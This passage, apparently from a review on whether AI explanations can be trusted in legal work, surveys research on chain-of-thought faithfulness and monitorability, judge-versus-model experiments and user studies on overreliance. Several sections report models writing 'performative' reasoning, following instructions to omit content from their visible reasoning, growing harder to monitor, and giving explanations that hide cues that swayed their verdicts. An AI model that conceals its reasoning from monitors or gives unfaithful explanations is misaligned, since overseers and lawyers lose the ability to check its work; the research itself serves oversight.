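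The researchers tested 12 open models from 2024 and 2025 on four tasks. The table shows three of the tasks for four of the larger models. The first figure in each cell is the percentage of cases where the decision matched the model's own form. The second is the percentage where it matched both before and after the edit.

| Model | Grading chemistry answers | Checking factual claims | Tracing computer code |
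|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 82 → 67 | 86 → 46 | 54 → 22 |
| Qwen3-32B | 85 → 75 | 85 → 50 | 66 → 24 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 → 64 | 81 → 59 | 60 → 43 |
| Qwen3-235B | 83 → 70 | 45 → 10 | 74 → 16 |

The drop is smallest in grading, where the model has to add up the entries to find the score, and larger when the model can reach a decision directly from the question. Qwen3-235B could work out a program's output from the code, so it often ignored the edited trace. This was defensible because the edit had made the trace wrong.

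The models followed edits that introduced an error more often than edits that removed one, even though a lawyer has more reason to expect a model to follow a correction. Part of the difference may be that corrections were only possible in cases the model had already got wrong, which were probably harder.

Firmer instructions helped only a little. The problem largely disappeared when the model passed the form to a separate program that computed the decision. An argument graph is faithful for the same reason when software calculates the verdict from it. Somov and colleagues switched off Qwen3's built-in reasoning mode, so their figures may not apply to models that reason at length before answering.

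### Reading the model's internal activity

A probe is a small program trained to predict something, such as a model's final answer, from the model's hidden states (also called activations).

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) built probes for DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, two large open models from 2025. They recorded each model's activations and final choice as it worked on multiple-choice questions, then trained a probe to predict that choice from the activations up to a random point in the reasoning. On a new question, the probe gives a probability for each option at every stage of the reasoning.

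The researchers compared the probe with answers forced by cutting the chain of thought short, and with a monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, that could read only the text. The monitor had to name the option the chain had reached so far or reply that it had not reached one.

On MMLU-Redux, whose questions mainly require recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start, while the monitor reached similar accuracy only later. In 215 of 522 chains, the probe's confidence in DeepSeek-R1's final choice was at least 90% from beginning to end. One question asked what "New World Order" meant. DeepSeek-R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's confidence in option B was above 90% throughout. The researchers call such reasoning "performative".

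Stopping DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence, and taking the probe's answer, kept 97% of the model's accuracy on these questions and used 68% fewer tokens.

The gap between probe and monitor doesn't prove that a model is hiding anything. The monitor will always lag behind the probe when a chain states its conclusion last, as law students learn to do. A probe can also detect information that the model isn't using, although the forced answers make that explanation less likely here.

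*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models settle on an answer internally at the same step as they do in writing. It tests nine open models on seven sets of questions, using the logit lens, the technique that Sadhu and colleagues applied to legal verdicts. A step counts as internally settled if the lens gives the correct answer a probability above 0.3, and as settled in writing if the correct answer has already appeared in the text. The score is the share of steps on which the two measures agree.

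Suppose the internal probabilities for the answer over five steps are 0.1, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, and the text states the answer only at the fifth step. The probabilities and the text agree at the first step, where neither indicates a settled answer, and at the fifth, where both do, so the score is 2/5, or 40%.

The average was 61.9%. Li and colleagues found that 58% of the mismatches they detected were steps in which the model kept writing after its internal answer had stabilised. Replacing the text in these steps left accuracy almost unchanged.

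The 61.9% is a rough figure. On MMLU-Pro, one of the seven sets, Qwen2.5 scored 90% with 7 billion parameters, 19% with 14 billion and 90% with 32 billion. The other six models also scored above 90% or below 26%. This split looks more like a quirk of the measurement than a difference in how the models reason. The definition also allows a model to score 100% by never finding the correct answer, either internally or in writing, so Li and colleagues also analyse right and wrong answers separately.

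### When the model needs the writing

Written reasoning follows the model's actual working more closely on harder questions. Boppana and colleagues also used GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps. On these questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together, so the text revealed the answer at about the same rate as the model reached it.

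To measure this, the researchers compared how fast the probe's accuracy and the monitor's accuracy rose over the chain. A difference of 0 means they rose at the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference fell from 0.417 on the recall questions to 0.012 on the science questions. For GPT-OSS 120B, it fell only from 0.435 to 0.227. Much of that model's reasoning on hard questions may therefore still have been performative.

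DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered, backtracked or announced a realisation about twice as often per step in chains where the probe was less confident. In a question about Python code, the probe first favoured the answer for an older version of the language. At step 38 the model wrote that the question concerned Python 3, and both the text and the probe switched to the right answer. But over many chains, the probe's reading did not reliably change when the model expressed doubt or announced a realisation. A visible change of mind can therefore suggest to a lawyer that the question was difficult for the model, but it does not reliably show when the model's answer changed.

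Li and colleagues, however, found that across their tests, agreement between the text and the internal answer tended to be lower where the chain of thought improved accuracy most. A chain can therefore be necessary and still be a poor guide to when the answer formed. Both studies used GPQA-Diamond, and their results there don't conflict. Li and colleagues' nine models scored between 70% and 81% on it, well above their average.

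OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* also supports reading the model's chain of thought. It reports that longer chains make its behaviour easier to monitor, and that monitors do far better with the chain than with only the model's actions and final outputs. Gema and colleagues saw no such benefit when a cue about the user's views came through a software tool, so the advantage depends on what the reader is trying to detect.

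Legal work includes both kinds of question. Listing the usual elements of negligence is close to recall, and a model may well settle on its answer before it writes any reasons. Deciding whether PAJ's delay was material requires combining a rule, a precedent and the policy's wording, so the written reasoning is more likely to contain real working. This is an inference from results on science questions, since none of these studies compared easy and hard legal problems.

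### Current models write down less of their working

Whether a question is hard enough to require written reasoning depends on the model. Boppana and colleagues found that the final answer was easier to predict at the start of the chain of thought in larger DeepSeek models than in smaller ones. Newer models can also do much more than older ones without writing out their reasoning.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, published *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) on 2 December 2026. The report concludes that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some of them faster than AISI had expected. According to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), without written working GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong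 competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models tested before it was about six minutes.

Those minutes don't directly measure legal difficulty. But the result weakens the reassurance from GPQA-Diamond, because GPT-6 Astra may no longer need to write out its steps on a problem where a 2025 model had to. Safety researchers had raised the issue before AISI's study. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September that these researchers saw Astra reasoning less in visible text.

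AISI also told models to leave particular content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, though they struggled to sustain it over tens of thousands of words. Because the test used explicit instructions, it does not show how often models omit things unprompted. The result still matters for legal software because vendors write instructions that the lawyer never sees.

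Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, studied how well models reason without a chain of thought and how well they can control what a chain contains. Models got better at reasoning without a chain as they got better at predicting text in their initial training, and some changes to model architecture also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful outputs) and training on text written by other models could increase models' control over their chains. Both abilities are imperfect indicators of how easy a model is to monitor, but the researchers expect more capable models to be harder to monitor through their chains.

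According to the commentary *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI attributes the decline in Astra's monitorability to greater capability and denies that the model's architecture or any direct training pressure on the chain of thought caused it. The commentary accepts that capability explains much of the decline, but objects that OpenAI did not consider the initial training data, which may now include many descriptions of how AI companies monitor chains of thought.

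A short chain of thought is ambiguous to someone checking legal analysis. The question may have been simple, or the model may have done several difficult steps without writing them down. In the second case, even full access to the chain would not reveal them.

### What reaches the lawyer

Lawyers who use commercial products rarely see the raw chains that these researchers studied. They usually get a summary or nothing, according to the developers' guides. Those studies are therefore weak evidence about the summaries. If a chain continues long after the answer has settled, a summary might leave out the part after that point, which would help the reader. But it might instead keep a polished recheck that changed nothing and leave out the abandoned argument about *Cutaia*.

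Outsiders can't repeat the cutting experiment on GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, because they would need the raw chain of thought and a way to make the model continue from a shortened version of it. They can still run a version of Somov and colleagues' test, because a checklist is ordinary text that the user can edit and send back.

Internal readings are even harder to obtain. A probe needs the model's activations, which exist only on the computers that run the model, and a hosted service sends back text. The developer can take such readings, and so can a law firm that runs an open-weight model on its own machines, though the firm would also need a specialist. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that methods for examining a model's internal workings are accessible mainly to people with advanced expertise.

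Even then, Boppana and colleagues' probe outputs only a probability for each of four options, and Sadhu and colleagues' readings show only which verdict the model is leaning towards. Neither identifies the rule or fact responsible, so neither provides a legal reason.

Some techniques turn internal readings into words. Patchscopes, from 2024, uses a language model to describe a hidden state in ordinary language. Li and colleagues used it only to check their logit-lens results, and the two methods agreed on about 75% of steps. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that language models could translate technical readings for non-experts, but warn that the translation can omit or invent causes. They recommend a fixed output format and a separate verification step. Without those, a sentence such as "the model relied on the notice clause" would need as much checking as the model's own explanation.

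A simpler aid would mark the sentence in the reasoning chain where the answer settled, so that a lawyer knew which steps to read first. Scalena and colleagues trained probes that can look for this point while the model is still writing. On the kind of maths problem used to train them, the probes picked the exact sentence in 4% to 27% of chains, depending on the model.

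## Experiments that give human judges and AI models the same case

Human judges also write reasons that may not match why they decided as they did. *Law, Politics, and Perception*, a book on judicial decision-making, describes how political scientists from the 1940s onwards came to view judges' opinions as an imperfect account of how they decide. An AI model's explanations may therefore be no less faithful than those that courts already accept. To test this, researchers have given judges, students and language models the same case file with a few details changed.

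### One war-crimes appeal in four versions

In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal based on a real case from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A military commander had supported an army that attacked civilians, and the trial court had convicted him of aiding and abetting its crimes. The main question on appeal was whether the prosecution had to prove that he "specifically directed" his help towards the crimes.

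The researchers varied the precedent and the defendant. Half of the judges received a precedent holding that specific direction is unnecessary, which supports the conviction, and the others received one that requires it, which supports reversal. Both precedents were real, nonbinding decisions of the tribunal. The defendant was either Ante Horvat, a Croat who regretted the violence and later helped lead a reconciliation commission, or Borislav Vuković, a Serb who ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. These details have no obvious bearing on specific direction.

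The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions, but the rates at which they upheld the two defendants' convictions differed by 45 percent. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and other legal and policy considerations but did not mention the defendant's characteristics.

This is evidence about the judges as a group. Each judge saw only one version of the case, so nobody can show that sympathy decided any particular opinion. The judges were not necessarily dishonest, since people may not notice what influences them. The two defendants differed in nationality as well as remorse, so "sympathy" may not be quite the right name for the influence.

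*Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2024) repeated the experiment with 91 students from elite US law schools and got the opposite result. The precedent affected the students' decisions, but the defendant did not. The judges' indifference to precedent was probably not due to the small sample, because *Judges in the Lab* (Spamann et al., 2021) also found no effect of precedent among 299 judges from seven countries who decided an international criminal appeal.

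### GPT-4o decides the appeal

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) ran each of the four versions of the case 25 times through a May 2024 release of OpenAI's GPT-4o. The table shows the percentage of each group that upheld the conviction. These percentages were calculated from the differences between groups that the paper reports.

| Group | Precedent for conviction | Precedent for reversal | Sympathetic defendant | Unsympathetic defendant |
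|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 judges | 65 | 86 | 56 | 93 |
| 91 students | 92 | 60 | 77 | 77 |
| GPT-4o (100 runs) | 98 | 76 | 90 | 84 |

In Posner and Saran's paper, the gap between the defendants is 37 points for the judges, smaller than in the 2016 paper. Posner and Saran used corrected data because three judges had voted to reverse although their reasoning supported affirming. They found no such contradiction in GPT-4o's output.

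GPT-4o's decisions resembled the students'. The precedent changed the rate at which it upheld convictions by 22 percentage points, while the 6-point difference between the defendants was not statistically significant. Posner and Saran call this formalism, which means following legal sources and disregarding everything else. GPT-4o was an imperfect formalist, since it upheld three-quarters of the convictions even when the precedent supported reversal.

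### What GPT-4o wrote, and what moved it

Posner and Saran also examined the paragraph of reasons that came with each decision. GPT-4o referred to precedent in 99% of its paragraphs, compared with 61% for the judges and 63% for the students. No group mentioned sympathy. For GPT-4o, this omission seems accurate, because sympathy had no detectable effect on its decisions. But when Posner and Saran changed the prompt, GPT-4o's reasons did not match its decisions in several ways.

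In one variation, the researchers told GPT-4o to consider the defendant's sympathetic or unsympathetic character, as real judges often do. Its paragraphs mentioned Horvat's work for reconciliation but dismissed it. Swapping the precedent no longer made a detectable difference, but a reader would have had no reason to suspect this, because 89% of the paragraphs still referred to precedent.

Under another prompt, GPT-4o evaluated the trial court's ruling as a legal scholar instead of deciding the appeal as a judge. The defendant's character then had a significant effect (p = 0.012), but GPT-4o never mentioned it in its reasons. Posner and Saran describe GPT-4o as acting more like a human judge under this prompt. But they report that it agreed with the conviction more often when the defendant was *sympathetic*, which is the reverse of what the human judges did. They tried about half a dozen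 kinds of prompt, so one result at this significance level could be chance. If the effect is real, changing GPT-4o's assigned role was enough to introduce an influence that its reasons did not disclose.

Posner and Saran also asked GPT-4o to decide as a legal realist, someone who thinks that judges do and should look beyond formal rules. GPT-4o gave less legalistic reasons and discussed the realities of modern warfare, but it upheld the conviction every time, as it had before. The results were again similar when they asked for a decision without reasons, so GPT-4o evidently didn't need to write out reasons to reach its decisions.

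The table shows that when Vuković was the defendant and the precedent supported reversal, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in 18 runs and reversed it in seven. The file was identical each time, so nothing in it can explain why the results differed. Yet in each paragraph GPT-4o presented its result as the one the law supports.

Later models gave mixed results. Posner and Saran ran four of them on the full documents, each at two settings for randomness. The defendant's character had a significant effect in four of those eight tests, one of them in the reverse direction. Gemini 3 Pro showed no effect at either setting, and GPT-4.1 showed an effect at only one. GPT-4o had worked from summaries of the longest documents, but it received the statement of facts and the briefs, which contained the cues, in full. Posner and Saran's suggestion that the summaries may have caused it to miss the cues therefore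 seems unlikely.

As in the tests with hints, irrelevant cues can sway a model without appearing in its reasons. *The Silent Judge* (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash compare pairs of answers labelled, for example, "new" and "old" or "expert" and "unknown". The labels shifted the verdicts, but none of the explanations acknowledged them, instead citing qualities such as clarity and completeness.

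### A car accident and a perfect score

In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 US federal judges 50 minutes to decide a dispute more typical of their work than a war-crimes appeal. A driver had injured a passenger, whose pain, scarring and lost enjoyment of life were worth $750,000. Nebraska law allowed her the full sum, but Kansas law at the time capped it at $250,000. The judges had to choose which state's law applied.

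The case varied in which party was more sympathetic, whether the accident happened in Kansas or Nebraska (both parties always lived in the other state), and where the court sat. A court in Wyoming had to follow a fixed rule and apply the law of the state where the accident happened. A court in South Dakota had to follow a looser standard and apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which Klerman and Spamann took to be the state where both parties lived.

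In 52% of cases, the judges reached the result that the researchers counted as correct, and sympathy had no detectable effect. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, then gave the same materials to GPT-5, 25 times in each of the eight versions. It reached the correct result in all 200 runs, so sympathy made no difference. Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 92% and GPT-4o 90%.

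The judges' 52% score combines 10 correct decisions in 13 cases under the Wyoming rule with 22 in 48 under the South Dakota standard, according to counts that Posner and Saran reproduce. So 26 of the 29 "errors" happened under the standard, and Posner and Saran doubt that it has only one right answer. The standard lists several contacts to weigh, including the place of injury, and one judge wrote a reasonable opinion for Kansas based on the accident, the hospital and the rental car all being there. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-5 was far more consistent than the judges, but not that half of the judges got the law wrong.

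Of the 17 judges in South Dakota who chose Nebraska law when both parties had lived in Kansas, nine wrote that the parties lived in different states. They had looked at where the driver lived at the time of the trial, not the accident. GPT-4o made the same mistake in 12 of its 21 wrong decisions.

The judges may also have had a reason they did not write down. Only 31% of them applied the capped law, although it was correct in 46% of their cases. Posner and Saran think some were reluctant to deny a badly injured woman full compensation. Klerman and Spamann themselves, in a 2023 post on the website Conflict of Laws, describe a different pattern, in which judges under the standard tended to apply the law of the place of the accident. The counts fit the first explanation slightly better, but neither pattern is strong enough to settle the matter. Of the 48 judges in South Dakota, 33 chose the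 uncapped law and 26 chose the law of the accident's location.

If reluctance to apply the cap did influence the judges, they could leave it unstated under the flexible standard. None of the 17 opinions mentioned the cap, whereas GPT-4o mentioned it in seven of its 21 wrong decisions. In Wyoming, where the fixed rule left less discretion, the two judges who avoided the cap had to say so, and both invoked a public policy exception. Two opinions are very little evidence, but the contrast suggests that explanations may need more probing under a flexible standard than under a fixed rule.

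### Why the right result does not vouch for the reasons

Posner and Saran reviewed GPT-5's opinions by hand and found them all clear, accurate and well written. One could argue, despite the doubts about faithfulness, that the model can be trusted enough to take its reasons at face value, because it states the rule, applies it to the facts, reaches the right result and ignores irrelevant details.

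Moving the court from Wyoming to South Dakota changes the governing law but not the facts of the accident, much as an authority swap does. GPT-5 changed its answer every time. The open models that Sadhu and colleagues tested changed theirs far less often. GPT-5's answers clearly depended on the choice-of-law doctrine that its opinions cited.

A correct result does not show how the model reached it. GPT-4.1 was correct in 100% of the South Dakota runs and in none of the Wyoming runs. Posner and Saran suggest that it favoured the law of the parties' home state regardless of the doctrine. A lawyer who saw only the South Dakota runs would have found no errors, and an opinion citing the South Dakota standard would have seemed to explain the results.

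GPT-5 passed the test that GPT-4.1 failed, but the experiment varied only three things, so it can't rule out the influence of others, such as a party's race or how well each side's lawyer had argued. It also doesn't test each reason separately. In one opinion, GPT-5 relied on a section of the Restatement (a summary of American law that courts often follow), two South Dakota precedents and the fact that the parties' relationship was centred in Nebraska. All of these support the same result, so GPT-5 might have reached it without either precedent.

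The case was also unusually simple. The court had already found the facts, one of the two briefs argued for the correct law, and the sympathetic details had no plausible legal role. Other legal files often contain disputed facts, as well as details that are relevant to one issue but prejudicial on another. Two hundred runs without an error suggest an error rate below about 1.5% on these eight files, but all eight are versions of one case.

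Models can respond to personal details in other roles. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026), 20 frontier models played jurors in controversial criminal cases and made 432,000 decisions in all. An emotional appeal could count against the defendant, and the political ideology assigned to a juror strongly affected the severity of the verdict. Those models were imitating particular people, so the result doesn't contradict GPT-5's. But it does show that language models don't always ignore such details, as the scholar prompt had already suggested for GPT-4o.

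### Courts do not depend on candour alone

Human judges, like AI models, can therefore give explanations that omit a real influence on their decisions. In the war-crimes appeal, the judges' reasons were probably less faithful than GPT-4o's under its original prompt. Lawyers still cannot treat the two kinds of explanation alike, because a judge's written reasons are only one of the things that keep a decision open to challenge.

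Lawyers can hear a judge's doubts in open court and answer them before the decision. On an appeal, several judges usually have to agree, so one person's sympathies carry less weight. If the stated reasons for a decision fail, a higher court can replace it without finding out what led the judges to it. Katz and Zamir, in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, add that having to write reasons is expected to make judges deliberate more carefully and keep closer to the law, though many decisions come without detailed reasons. The experiments removed most of these safeguards. Posner and Saran acknowledge that real judges have clerks, colleagues and far more time.

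Appeal is a limited safeguard, because a court that reads a sound opinion about specific direction will uphold it even if the judge who wrote it would have decided differently for the other defendant. Still, judges differ in their sympathies, so a litigant who loses before one may win before another. If many courts or insurers use the same model, the same hidden influence may affect all their decisions, and a second opinion from that model is not independent.

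Posner and Saran see a further problem with making an AI judge behave like a human one. To copy the judges in the first experiment, it would have to let sympathy influence its decisions while writing as if only the law mattered. They find it hard to imagine a democracy accepting such a system. Anyone who argues that an explanation only has to justify the result, whatever caused it, would have to address this objection.

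A model is easier to challenge than a judge in one way, because a lawyer can run it on the same appeal with Horvat as the defendant and again with Vuković. A judge can't forget the first version before deciding the second, so Spamann and Klöhn could only compare groups of judges. The lawyer would need to run each version several times, because a model's decision can change between identical runs. When Posner and Saran repeated their 100 GPT-4o runs with settings meant to reproduce the same output, 24 of the decisions changed.

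## Experiments on whether explanations help readers catch AI errors

Few lawyers will run a model several times on altered facts before they rely on its answer. Most will read the explanation and decide whether to believe it. An explanation can get high ratings from expert graders, or accurately reflect how the model reached its answer, without helping a lawyer notice that the answer is wrong. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* treats utility, meaning whether an explanation helps people do what they are trying to do, as a separate quality.

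Researchers test whether explanations help by showing people a mixture of right and wrong AI answers. Error recovery is the share of wrong AI answers that a person replaces with the right one, and overreliance is the share that the person accepts. The two rates need not add up to 100%, because a person can also replace a wrong answer with a different wrong one.

### Questions from the law-school admission test

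Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, used logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for US law schools. The questions require careful reading of short arguments but no knowledge of law. The 80 participants each answered ten questions and saw GPT-5's answer to every one. The researchers chose the questions so that GPT-5 was right on six and wrong on four.

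Participants were randomly assigned to four groups of 20. The first group saw only GPT-5's answer. The second also saw GPT-5's explanation, the third also saw an explanation written by people, and the fourth also saw the probability that GPT-5 gave for each option.

| What participants saw | Right AI answers accepted (%) | Error recovery (%) | Overall accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5 | 27.5 | 48.5 |
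| Answer and GPT-5's explanation | 89.2 | 47.5 | 72.5 |
| Answer and human explanation | 68.3 | 36.2 | 55.5 |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0 | 35.0 | 47.0 |

Overall accuracy combines the other two columns. GPT-5 was right on 60% of the questions and wrong on 40%, so for the group that read its explanations:

(0.6 × 89.2%) + (0.4 × 47.5%) = 53.5% + 19.0% = 72.5%

The group that saw explanations made 200 decisions. It accepted 107 of 120 right answers and corrected 38 of 80 wrong ones. The group that saw only the answers accepted 75 right answers and corrected 22 wrong ones. The first group made 48 more correct decisions, 32 by accepting GPT-5's right answers and 16 by correcting its wrong ones.

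Someone who accepted every answer would have scored 60%. Only the group that saw GPT-5's explanations did better than that. Participants who saw the answers without explanations scored below 60%.

This is the best evidence so far that an AI explanation can help a reader find an AI mistake, and it counts against the view that fluent reasons only make people agree uncritically. The improvement in recovery is less certain than the improvement in accuracy, because the paper prints identical test statistics for the two measures, probably a copying error, and reports comparisons between pairs of groups only for accuracy. Even with the explanations, participants failed to correct 42 of the 80 wrong answers.

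The form of the explanations may have mattered. Cohen and colleagues asked GPT-5 for a sentence or two on each of the four options, including how it related to the argument. Comments on every option make it easier to see that a rejected one was better, but a legal memorandum more often argues for a single conclusion. The human explanations were also a weaker comparison than the label "expert" suggests. A commercial preparation guide supplied those for the correct options, and the researchers behind an earlier study wrote those for the wrong ones.

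The participants were science, technology, engineering and mathematics students recruited through university mailing lists. They were not selected for legal skill, and lawyers might behave differently. The task also probably made the explanations look more useful than they would be in legal work, because the question contained everything needed to find the right answer. A reader of a memorandum on PAJ's claim, by contrast, could follow every step and still not know that *Hernandez* was missing.

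### Visual puzzles

The same researchers got a different result with puzzles in which people choose which of eight panels completes a grid of shapes. In the first of two experiments, 27 students answered each puzzle alone, again after seeing an AI's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation of that answer. The explanation was either a paragraph by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heatmap of the image regions that most affected the answer of DCNet, a network trained on such puzzles.

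The students' accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer, then stayed about the same (48.8%) after they saw its explanation. Their average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.66 at first, 3.61 after the answer and 3.81 after the explanation. The last increase was small but statistically significant, and it came without any gain in accuracy.

In the second experiment, 100 students worked in five groups. They solved 24.6% of the puzzles without AI and between 53.5% and 60.5% with it, regardless of what accompanied the AI's answer. Students who read Claude's explanations corrected 16.2% of its wrong answers. Those who saw DCNet's probabilities corrected 37.5%, but the differences among the groups in the share of wrong answers corrected narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055).

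Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit LSAT questions better than shape puzzles. Readers can compare an explanation of an LSAT question directly with the text, but they have to turn sentences about a puzzle back into shapes. The researchers accept that this may not fully explain the difference in results, because the model changed as well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, solved only 10 of 16 puzzles in a check and sometimes had trouble counting the shapes.

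Law is made of words, so the LSAT result may be the better guide when the reader has the relevant text at hand. A lawyer with PAJ's policy open can compare it with a paragraph about the notice clause. But without the text of *Cutaia*, a lawyer is in much the same position as the students with the puzzles, and a fluent account of what the court held may only increase the lawyer's confidence.

In the first experiment, when a student's own answer differed from the AI's, the least confident students switched to the AI's answer in 81.8% of cases, compared with 35.9% for the most confident. A lawyer who reaches a firm view before reading the memorandum may likewise be harder to sway, which helps only if that view is right.

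### Evidence beside the explanation

If checking against the source helps readers catch errors, easy access to the source should matter. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested this with fact-checking in *Show me the evidence*. They showed 208 online workers eight claims, such as that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. The small open model Qwen2.5-14B judged each claim true or false and gave its certainty as a percentage. Workers could click once to open two documents on which the model had based its verdict, without leaving the window.

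One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read an explanation of why the model was more or less certain, and the third read text that only restated the verdict and the percentage. Participants had five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

Participants said they had used the documents in 67.8% of their decisions, more than any other source of information. But explanations made them less likely to open every document. Of those without a real explanation, 83% did so, compared with 57% of those who read an explanation of the verdict and 55% of those who read an explanation of the uncertainty.

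Reading less did not clearly lead to more mistakes. Participants accepted 35.5% of the wrong verdicts without an explanation, 39.5% with an explanation of the verdict and 32.1% with an explanation of the uncertainty, and the type of explanation had no significant effect on reliance. One interpretation is that explanations work as summaries, and people go to the documents when a summary looks wrong. Several participants described doing this. But Warren and colleagues planned the study to detect medium-sized effects, so it could have missed a modest increase in overreliance.

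The study is weaker evidence about the documents themselves. Every group could open them, so the study doesn't show how many wrong verdicts participants would have accepted without them. Choosing to do more research is also an easier standard to meet than error recovery, because the participant doesn't have to find the right answer.

Warren and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people followed only 10% to 28% of links to outside sources. In this study, all but three of the 208 participants opened at least one document. Readers will probably check a sentence that relies on *Hernandez* more often if the tool displays the relevant passage next to it than if the tool links to a database.

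People who trusted the AI more tended to use its explanations more (a correlation of 0.26) and the documents less (−0.29). These correlations are weak and do not show whether the trust or the reading habits came first. They are consistent with the readers most likely to accept a mistake also being the least likely to check the documents that would reveal it.

Participants also complained that they did not know who had written the documents, information the researchers had deliberately removed. Without it, some took statistics as a sign that a source was reliable. Lawyers normally know which court decided a case and when, and could use this to discount a document that looks authoritative but is not binding.

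### Warnings about reliability

Software can show how confident it is in an answer instead of giving reasons. This helps readers catch errors only if the confidence tends to be lower for wrong answers. In the LSAT experiment, GPT-5 often gave wrong answers a very high probability, and the group that saw its probabilities did no better than the group that saw only the answers.

DCNet's probabilities for the puzzles were more spread out. After the experiment, Cohen and colleagues used the existing answers to test a rule in which software accepts DCNet's answer if its first choice leads its second by more than 10 percentage points, and otherwise keeps the student's answer. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, higher than any group achieved. Nobody has tried the rule on new participants.

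People respond to a model's confidence score even when it is unrelated to accuracy. Warren and colleagues balanced their eight claims so that the model was wrong equally often at high and low certainty. Participants still used 62.6% of the high-certainty verdicts, compared with 46.5% of the low-certainty ones.

Confidence scores can mislead in law too. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) tested three consumer services in early 2026 on 60 problems in Indian contract law, asking for a verdict and a confidence score out of 10. ChatGPT, running GPT-5.2, gave a wrong verdict with a score of 9 or 10 on 6.7% of the problems, compared with 15.0% for Perplexity and 31.7% for Meta AI. Meta AI's average score across all the problems was 9.1. The prompt told the models to act as senior judges and reach a definite verdict, which may have raised the scores.

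Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) also tested a warning, this time about bias, in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*. They had 48 people without legal expertise decide whether to grant parole. The researchers took the profiles from real American arrest records and rearranged them so that the same criminal histories appeared equally often for each sex and for Black and white candidates. Participants decided some cases alone, some with an AI recommendation, and some with both a recommendation and a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias.

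With the charts, participants' decisions showed significantly less ethnic and sex bias than their unaided decisions. The recommendations, which the researchers had balanced between groups, may account for much of this reduction. The improvement in fairness over the same kind of recommendation without a chart was marginal.

A random number generator produced the bias figures on the charts, so the experiment tests how people react to a warning, not whether real software could give an accurate one. It also separates utility from faithfulness unusually cleanly, since a chart that described no actual system still seems to have made people slightly fairer.

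### When an explanation discourages an appeal

People who lose a case also read explanations, and it is often up to them whether anyone looks for an error. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine an unfavourable court decision made with the help of AI. Some received an explanation of how the AI worked, others received an explanation of how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest received none.

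*People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a ResponseSource press release of 10 November 2026, reports that confidence in the reliability of the process rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one, on a seven-point scale. Intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 among people who learned how the AI worked, and to 4.33 among those who learned how it had reached its recommendation.

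The release presents this as a way for courts to strengthen their legitimacy, and it may be. Hopeless appeals cost money and delay other cases, and a good explanation should persuade some people that they lost fairly. Whether the fall in appeals is good depends on which appeals people stop bringing.

Suppose a court makes 100 unfavourable decisions, 20 of them wrong, and half of the losing parties appeal whether or not the decision was right. That gives 50 appeals, 10 of them against wrong decisions. The court then adds explanations, and appeals drop to 40. If the explanations discourage everybody equally, only 8 of those appeals are against wrong decisions. If they help people recognise a mistake, the number might be 12. The total is 40 in both cases, so we cannot tell from a fall in appeals whether the explanations helped people recognise mistakes.

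The press release mentions no comparison between sound and mistaken decisions, which is needed to tell these cases apart. It does report that feeling respected was the strongest driver of the link between explanations and trust, accounting for 61% to 72% of it. This is not reassuring, because a courteous letter can make a person feel respected whether or not the decision is correct.

Metikoš and van Domselaar distinguish two reasons for letting people contest a court's decision: to correct errors and to respect their dignity. An explanation could respect a person's dignity while making errors less likely to be corrected. A court might give such an explanation without noticing the problem, but an insurer could do it on purpose by testing several refusal letters and sending whichever produces the fewest complaints.

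*Having Your Day in Robot Court*, an earlier study by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, also measured how fair people thought a process was. It found that ordinary people consider human judges fairer than AI judges, and that a hearing and a more interpretable decision reduce the difference. Neither this study nor the Dublin one followed real litigants. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice*, a review published in July 2026, found no study of how AI-assisted processes in the UK justice system affected the people whose cases went through them.

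### Trials of AI-assisted legal work

Randomised trials with realistic legal tasks are closer to legal practice, but they have mostly measured the finished work. The first, *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), found that GPT-4 made law students much faster but improved their analysis only slightly and inconsistently.

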